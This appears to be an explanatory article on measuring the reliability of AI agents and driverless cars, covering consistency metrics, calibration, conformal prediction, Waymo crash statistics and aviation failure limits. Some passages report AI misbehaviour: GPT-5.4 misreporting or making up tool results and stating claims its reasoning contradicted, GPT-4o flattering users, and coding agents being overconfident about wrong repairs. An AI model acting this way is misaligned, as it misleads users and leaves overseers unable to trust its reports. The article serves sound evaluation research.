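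The 35% also assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task. If an agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass@10 and pass^10 are both 90%. An agent with an average success rate of 90% can therefore have a pass^10 anywhere from 35% to 90%.

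Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and had each model try every task 20 times. Programs checked the final state of the records, so an agent failed if it changed the wrong record or made an extra change. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4% of single attempts, 9 points below Claude Opus 5, but completed only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times, 30 points below. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% all 20 times.

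Opus 5's successes are concentrated on tasks that it nearly always gets right. If it instead had a 66.5% chance of succeeding on every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row. This concentration makes it easier to decide which tasks to give it. But many failed attempts in the study ended normally after valid actions, so a company couldn't find them by looking for error messages.

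Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the average success rate of ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. If every part of a task were equally hard and independent, the success rate on a task four times as long would be the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. This calculation predicts 33% for Qwen3 30B, but the actual rate was 22%. For the average over all ten models it predicts 34%, but the actual rate was 50.5%, so the calculation can either overestimate or underestimate success.

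### Easy questions, 16 times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four similar ones. Eighteen models answered each question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total.

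If a model answers c of n runs correctly, the estimate of pass^k for one question is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all sets of k runs in which every answer is correct. With five correct runs out of six and k = 4, this is 5/15, or 33%. The simpler estimate, (5/6)^4, gives 48%, but this method gives values that are too high on average.

| Model | Correct on one attempt | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
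| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models average 85.8% in the last column. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between solving a group at least once and solving it every time a reliability gap, but only part of it is inconsistency. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, hardly varies from run to run, but it gets about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time, and these are spread over about ten groups. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model failed on all six runs. Asking the same model again wouldn't help with those, and asking another model may not either, since in one group 15 of the 18 models failed the same question.

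Errors in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned longer, the share of mathematical groups it answered perfectly rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but the share of visual groups rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

These figures don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more consistent. People answered 90.8% of the first questions in each group correctly, below the single-attempt scores of the leading models, and nobody asked them the same question several times.

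### Twelve measures of reliability

Success rates leave out how an agent reached its result and how much damage it did when it failed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar use of time and money |
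| Robustness | Performance after tool faults, after changes to data formats and tool interfaces, and after rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, all of which compare the agent's stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule, and how mild the violations are when they occur |

If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

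(2p − 1)²

Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability. The scores are somewhat too high with so few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.2 over five runs because its results often split four to one or five to zero by chance.

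Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.9, as does one that falls from 20% to 18%.

The safety score is

1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

where a language model judges the severity, and low, medium and high count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers left safety out because an average would hide rare disasters: an agent that does severe harm on 1% of tasks has a safety score of 0.99, and would lose only 0.0025 in an average of four dimensions. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement that an agent must meet. But the safety score is itself an average and has the same weakness as expected harm: minor violations on 4% of tasks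 also give 0.99.

### Fifteen models over two years

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models did 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers dropped 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers also gave each agent five rephrasings of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and used a program to inject faults such as time-outs into 20% of tool calls.

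Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled faults and changed data formats well, but rephrasing the request made several models perform much worse on GAIA. This may be because an agent that misreads a request on τ-bench still takes one of a few permitted actions, whereas on GAIA it can start an entirely different web search.

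The good results for faults are weaker evidence than they look. In the published code outline, the program injects a fault into 20% of calls, then retries each of those calls up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. A fault therefore reaches the agent on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls.

It is also hard to compare progress in reliability with progress in accuracy. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. But every agent scores at least 0.84 for robustness, which leaves little room to improve. Weak agents can also score high on consistency by failing every time, and the least accurate agent has a higher outcome consistency than ten of the other 14. The scores for individual measures are therefore more informative than the overall trend.

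The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and had a language model judge safety. They also turned off random word choice where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. None of the models belongs to the generation that leads *Humanity's First Exam*.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

The researchers argue that making agents more capable is enough only if they reach perfect accuracy. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence, but two agents with the same lower success rate can differ in how predictably they fail. A company can route tasks to people if an agent always fails on the same tenth of them, but it has to check everything if the agent fails on a random tenth.

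However, the objection gets stronger well before accuracy is perfect. The chance of at least one failure in k tasks can't be more than k times the failure rate, whether or not the failures are related. At a 90% success rate this gives no useful limit for ten tasks, but at 99.9% it means that all ten succeed at least 99% of the time. High accuracy therefore does bring consistency, but not robustness, because the 99.9% applies only to the conditions of the test. It also can't be used to predict which task in a thousand will fail.

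Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time, so the researchers suggest that users choose the measures that suit their purpose.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An agent that can't avoid failing may still be able to warn people. Suppose three agents each do ten tasks, succeed on six, and state their confidence in every result:

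| | Confidence on the 6 successes | Confidence on the 4 failures | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% on all | 60% on all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Agent B | 80% on four, 40% on two | 80% on one, 40% on three | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Agent C | 95% on all | 85% on all | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Agent B is perfectly calibrated because it succeeds on four of the five tasks it rates at 80% and two of the five it rates at 40%. Agent C states 95% confidence on 60% of its tasks and succeeds at all of them, but it states 85% on the other 40% and fails them all. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate weighted by share of tasks, is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

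Discrimination is the chance that an agent's confidence is higher on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it failed.

The Brier score combines the two by averaging (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Agent C ranks last, although it would be the most useful of the three to anyone with a record of its past results. They could accept its work whenever its confidence is above 90% and check the rest, while no such rule would help with Agent A.

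The Princeton study's predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, and it can be high even if an agent's confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 80.0% of the time and has a predictability score of 0.81. If it had stated 80% confidence on every task, it would have scored 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. Its discrimination, which measures how well its confidence separates successes from failures, is 0.54, slightly lower than that of the least accurate agent. A model can learn how often it fails without learning to predict when. The study found that newer models were generally better calibrated, especially Anthropic's, while discrimination had improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA.

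### Do coding agents know when their code is wrong?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software repair tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after reviewing the finished repair.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after review | Discrimination before the attempt | Discrimination after review |
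|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the repair seems to have made the estimates slightly worse, perhaps because wrong code can look plausible. But with 100 tasks, each discrimination figure is uncertain by more than 0.1, so the difference could be chance. Estimates made partway through didn't predict success any better. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of the attempts, whether or not they eventually succeeded.

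Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. It also raised Claude's discrimination from 0.55 to 0.64, though this too could be chance. It lowered GPT's confidence by about the same amount on good and bad repairs, and a simple statistical correction based on past results would have calibrated the estimates better.

Training may help more than prompting. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small agent in text-based games when its stated confidence matched the outcome. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. This ability would be useful for an agent like Opus 5, which fails mostly on particular tasks, but much less useful for one that fails occasionally on any task.

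### Selective answering

A system that discriminates well can answer the cases where its confidence is above a cutoff and pass the rest to a person. With a cutoff of 70%, Agent B in the example would handle five of the ten tasks and get four right, raising its success rate from 60% to 80%. Agent A would have to handle all ten or none.

A tester can bound the error rate for answers above the cutoff by fixing the cutoff first and then testing on new cases. If 300 independent answers above the cutoff contain no errors, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the error rate among such answers is below 1%. The test gives no information about cases below the cutoff, which someone has to handle.

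In the Princeton study, selective answering, in which an agent declines some tasks, helped most models modestly on GAIA. On τ-bench, most models did no better than if they had declined tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. Discrimination there has improved, but evidently too little to be of much use so far. The agents also rated their confidence only after finishing the task, when a refund may already have gone out. An agent that can take irreversible actions needs to give its estimate before it acts.

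The guarantee fails when the inputs change. Suppose an insurer's agent is right on 99% of the claims it rates above the cutoff, and then the insurer introduces a new type of policy, which the agent misreads with full confidence. The agent will keep accepting claims at the same rate but make more errors, and the insurer would find out only by checking a sample of the accepted claims.

### Conformal prediction

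Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. It works with any model that assigns a probability to each answer. For a 90% guarantee:

1. Take 99 cases with known answers that the model hasn't trained on.
2. For each case, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 0.7.
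4. For a new case, list every answer with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 30%.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the correct answer is on the list. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the lists will then be long, which is a sign that the model can't distinguish between the answers.

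The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 cases and over easy and hard inputs. With any one set, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. If 90% of a camera's images come from daytime, the lists could contain the right answer 95% of the time by day and 45% by night, and the guarantee would still hold. A tester can fix this by using separate cutoffs for day and night, with enough known cases for each. The method is harder to apply to open-ended tasks such as repairing a program, because nobody can list every possible repair.

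The guarantee assumes that a new case is equally likely to fall at any place in the order, and a shift in the inputs breaks that assumption. If fog lowers the probabilities that the model gives to correct answers, so that only 60% of them reach the 30% cutoff, the lists will contain the right answer 60% of the time. If only the mix of conditions has changed, and the tester knows how, reweighting the known cases can restore the guarantee, much as importance sampling does. Reweighting can't restore it for a condition that the known cases don't include.

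### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate detector may catch such conditions. It scores how different each input is from familiar ones, for example by comparing the network's internal values with those for the training data, and hands the input to a person if the score is too high. The same argument about order guarantees that if the cutoff is the 95th smallest score among 99 familiar inputs, the detector will flag at most 5% of new familiar inputs.

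That limits only false alarms. No similar guarantee exists for how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch, because nobody can draw a random sample of all possible unfamiliar inputs. Testers use stand-ins instead, and the results depend on which ones they choose. For example, pure noise, one of the stand-ins Corso and colleagues used, is much easier to recognise than a tissue slide from an unfamiliar scanner.

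If unfamiliar inputs are rare, false alarms can still outnumber real ones, as they can when a judge looks for rare harmful answers. Even the 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds after the inputs shift. If a hospital replaces its scanner, for example, the detector may flag every slide, including those the network would have classified correctly.

Models can also be wrong about familiar inputs. The mugs and neon signs in *Humanity's First Exam* are ordinary objects, and models still misread them. A detector that looks for unfamiliar inputs would probably not flag most of those questions, and an attacker can craft inputs that look familiar.

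## What do the records of systems in use show?

After release, a system's failures come from the real input distribution, so evaluators don't have to guess it. Driverless cars have the fullest public record. US rules require their operators to report crashes, and Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the country, also publishes how far its cars drive.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

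| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

The top row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If crashes happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The exact 95% interval works as it does for failures in a test, except that it limits the expected number of crashes, λ. Its upper end solves

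e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025

which gives λ = 8.77. The lower end is 0.62. Dividing both by 271.3 million miles gives a rate of between 0.23 and 3.2 serious crashes per 100 million miles, with a best estimate of 1.1. The human benchmark is about 21, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%. Chance errors in the benchmark hardly matter, because it covers billions of miles.

The interval doesn't account for misclassified crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if its report to the regulator listed an alleged serious injury or death and the police also recorded one. A human driver's crash needs only the police record. Waymo also marks a crash as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the police report in time. The count of 3 may therefore be too low, but even 6 serious crashes would be a 90% reduction.

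### How Waymo builds the comparison

Driverless-car companies have had to report far smaller crashes than people usually report to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' velocities changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which company and police records both cover better.

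People also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo corrects for this in the bottom row of the table, which raises the human rate by almost half. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows have no such correction, so they may understate the difference.

Whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles matters even more. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's crash rate is like the second figure, because it is the number of crashes its cars are involved in divided by the miles they drive. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for human drivers too. For the United States in 2022, this gives 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes.

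Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, for an average of 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, it should be compared with the rate human drivers would have with the same mix, which is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A fleet with 4 crashes per million miles is therefore worse than the average human driver in the city but better than human drivers in the same areas.

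The adjustment doesn't account for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, and none of the cities gets much snow. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reports an objection from Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the human benchmark partly answers this objection, but the result still can't be applied to driving on freeways or in snow.

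### Does an independent study agree?

Liu also said he hadn't seen an unbiased analysis, because the company controls what it shares. Waymo pointed to the data it publishes for anyone to download. Six months later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, published its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

The researchers read the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of the 736 crashes, 22% qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving without a human driver over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. This is 68% below the rate for human drivers. The 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, counting only the statistical uncertainty in the 64 crashes.

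The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), puts Waymo's injury crash rate 81% below that of human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. The rate for all police-reportable crashes varied more between cities. It was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that figure is based on little driving.

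The study's analysis is independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. The study may also be slightly unfair to Waymo, because the human figures include only crashes reported to the police, and many reportable crashes go unreported.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often. This is good evidence that the cars don't avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that others hit them. But neither study counts crashes that a driverless car causes without being hit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. If nothing touched the Waymo, this crash wouldn't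 count in its record, even if it had happened on a city street. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the comparison is consistent.

### Empty cars, new software and deaths

Driverless taxis often travel with nobody inside. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that he would expect them to do a third as much harm to occupants as ordinary taxis for this reason alone. If a driverless taxi carries one passenger half the time and is otherwise empty, it has an average of 0.5 occupants, while an ordinary taxi with the same passengers has 1.5 because it also has a driver.

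In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured how empty cars affect the comparison of injuries. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when only cars with someone inside were counted, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in crashes where airbags deploy is also 82%, so empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

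Software updates are harder to deal with, because most of the record comes from versions no longer on the road. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo answers that most of its miles are recent and that splitting the data leaves too few crashes to analyse.

The published totals allow a rough version of Koopman's test. In an earlier update, Waymo (2026) reported 47 fewer serious crashes over 220 million miles to the end of March, a 94% reduction, which also implies 3 crashes. So the cars had no recorded serious crashes over the next 51 million miles, compared with about 8 expected for human drivers. By the rule of three, the cars' expected number could still be as high as 3, so those three months alone support a reduction of about 60% or more. Recent crashes are the most likely to be missing police reports, so the zero is less certain than the earlier count.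 For crashes causing any injury, the same subtraction gives roughly 30 against 160 expected, so the advantage has not shrunk.

Three months can still include several updates, and a dangerous update may not cause a crash. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. A car that does this without hitting anyone doesn't raise the crash rate. The rate also depends on the remote staff who assist the cars, so it could change if the company assigned more cars to each person.

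Waymo's cars have been in too few fatal crashes to show whether they are safer than the average driver. After 127 million miles, they had been in two, neither directly Waymo's fault. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this is a higher rate than the national average of one death per 80 million miles. But the exact confidence interval for two events runs from 0.24 to 7.2, or one fatal crash per 18 million to 524 million miles, so the fleet could be more than six times safer than the average driver or more than four times as dangerous. Raifman's comparison also mixes units, because it compares crashes per vehicle with deaths per mile driven by everyone.

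Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths, and Koopman estimates that doing so will take around 2 billion miles of driving. The 275 million miles in the RAND calculation would be enough only if nobody died.

### Failure rates in real conversations

For language models, the equivalent of mileage is the number of replies. OpenAI has published failure rates in real ChatGPT conversations as part of its work on forecasting misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues compared these rates with results from the company's usual pre-release test, which uses prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.

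| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4 in use, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4 on the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 | 6.7% |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | 21.0% |
| Hate | 17.8 | 39.0 | 5.7% |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 13.7 | 16.9% |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.2 | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 4.6 | 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.3% |

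Failure rates are far higher in the test than in use, as expected, but the order of the problems also differs. GPT-5.4 failed the test on violence more than twice as often as on sexual content, yet in use, failures on sexual content were eight times as common as failures on violence. The model passed every test prompt on extremism and non-violent crime but sometimes failed on both in use.

Dishonesty was more common than any of these. GPT-5.4 stated something as fact that its own reasoning contradicted in 322 replies per 100,000. It misreported what its tools had done, or made up their results, in 207 replies per 100,000, up from 65 for GPT-5.2.

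Some of the changes between models are uncertain. The extremism rate comes from about 32 cases in 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 but only about two in 200,000 for GPT-5.2, so the apparent sixfold rise could easily be twofold or twentyfold. Rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use, often by more than they changed between models. News events, new users or revised instructions to the model could all cause this, so a higher rate after a release doesn't prove that the new model is worse.

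The ChatGPT figures exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding agent, and users who don't let the company train on their data.

Outsiders can use public conversations to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but these estimates are much less reliable for work as an agent. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared such estimates with OpenAI's real rates for five models and found that 95% were within a factor of about 11. But for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to work as an agent, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Public conversations are mostly short chats, so they contain little evidence of how a model behaves during a long task.

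### How OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery

A measured failure rate covers only the failures that someone thought to count. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

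OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The pre-release evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results and released the update.

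The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A larger trial would probably not have helped. People often like being flattered, so the model's sycophancy raised its approval score, and more users would only have made the misleading result more precise. OpenAI needed a separate measure of whether the model agreed with people when it shouldn't. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that it would block a release over such behaviour even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

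OpenAI now also searches real conversations for failures that it has no category for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, a user asked for a program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT didn't check what the user meant and wrote one that deleted entire rows.

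This search can find new kinds of failure but can't measure how common they are, because it favours conversations with unhappy users. It would also be bad at finding sycophancy, which tends to put users in a better mood.

### What incident databases can show

An incident database collects reports of things that went wrong, and a single detailed report can reveal a failure that no test covered. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi then drove about 20 feet to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian. This one case shows that a car needs to detect a person underneath it. California's regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the crash, so the company's own report may not be enough.

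Many reports together can show which kinds of failure are more common than others. Jang compared driverless cars' crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human drivers' crashes. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 19% to 56% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large.

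A crash type's share of all crashes doesn't show how often it happens per mile. For example, if single-vehicle crashes are 5% of a self-driving fleet's crashes and 20% of human drivers' crashes, but the fleet crashes five times as often per mile overall, it still has more single-vehicle crashes per mile than people do. Waymo's mileage rules this out for its cars, which had 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 72 over the same distance. Most other companies don't publish the mileage needed for this comparison.

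Raw crash counts can rank companies in the wrong order. The insurance institute's researchers found 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo and 50 for Cruise, including those with a human supervisor. But *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), using mileage that both companies had reported to California's regulators, found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was lower than that of human ride-hail drivers and Cruise's was far higher.

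The reports can be misleading in other ways. Companies tow any driverless car that can't resume driving itself. Only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, but this difference doesn't show that driverless cars suffer more damage. Companies also fill in the forms differently. When the front seat is empty, Waymo enters "None" for the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who selects "None" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. The written descriptions can also omit important details. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, 20 had descriptions that didn't mention the airbag or give any other sign that the crash was serious enough to report.

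Reporting rules also change. Until 2025, US rules counted a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park as a reportable crash. The reporting threshold rose that year, so a later fall in reports could be due to the rule change alone.

Databases that cover AI in general, such as the AI Incident Database, rely largely on press reports and have no measure of how much the systems are used, as mileage is for cars. Suppose reports of harm from chatbots double in a year while the number of conversations triples. Harm per conversation has fallen by a third if journalists cover the same share of cases as before, but it has risen by a third if they have lost interest and cover only half that share. The count of reports is the same either way, and only the developers know how many conversations there were.

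## How low must a failure rate be, and what evidence is accepted?

Tests and crash records can show how often a system fails, but somebody still has to decide how often is acceptable. Aviation has numerical limits for this. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives a maximum average frequency for each class of severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum frequency per flight hour |
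|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. An aircraft with 100 such failures, each exactly at the limit, could average one catastrophe every 10 million flight hours. The limit comes from the guidance. The regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects one during the service life of all aircraft of that type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a failure at the limit has about a 6% chance of happening to at least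 one of them.

No test programme could confirm such a rate, because that would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two parts to fail. One has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, and the other fails once in a million hours, so the catastrophe is expected once in a billion hours. The FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone, because the assumptions behind it are uncertain. The regulation also forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic.

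These calculations cover hardware. As Pai explains, aviation sets no failure rate for conventional software and instead requires a stricter development process when an error would have worse consequences. The FAA also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. A one-in-a-billion standard for AI would therefore be a requirement that aviation has never set for its software.

### Failures per hour and per demand

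Makers of industrial safety equipment use the standard IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the failure limits for these levels in two forms, depending on how often the equipment has to act. Each time it has to act is called a demand.

| Level | At most one demand a year: chance of failing on a demand | More frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour |
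|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million |

The columns roughly agree when a demand occurs once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A system that fails on a tenth of those demands has a dangerous failure about once every 88,000 hours, which is close to the SIL 1 limit in the right-hand column.

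When demands are frequent, a low chance of failure per demand can still mean many failures. The chip maker Analog Devices points out that equipment with one demand an hour would fail about once a shift if it only just met the per-demand limit for SIL 1. A language model that answers one request in 100,000 harmfully would be well within the per-demand limit for SIL 4, but at a billion requests a day it would give 10,000 harmful answers.

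### From a system target to an error rate for the model

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams. In its simplified example, human drivers have 10 deaths per billion hours of such driving. The developers allow the system one death per billion hours in one situation, where the car ahead steers around a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane.

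The situation arises once every 50 hours. A car that doesn't react always hits the vehicle, and one crash in ten is fatal. The system's chance of failing to react can therefore be at most

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or 1 in 2 million encounters. Now suppose a learned detector has a backup that catches 99.9% of its misses. The detector itself may then miss 1 vehicle in 2,000, and 6,000 encounters without a miss would support that claim, compared with 6 million for the whole system.

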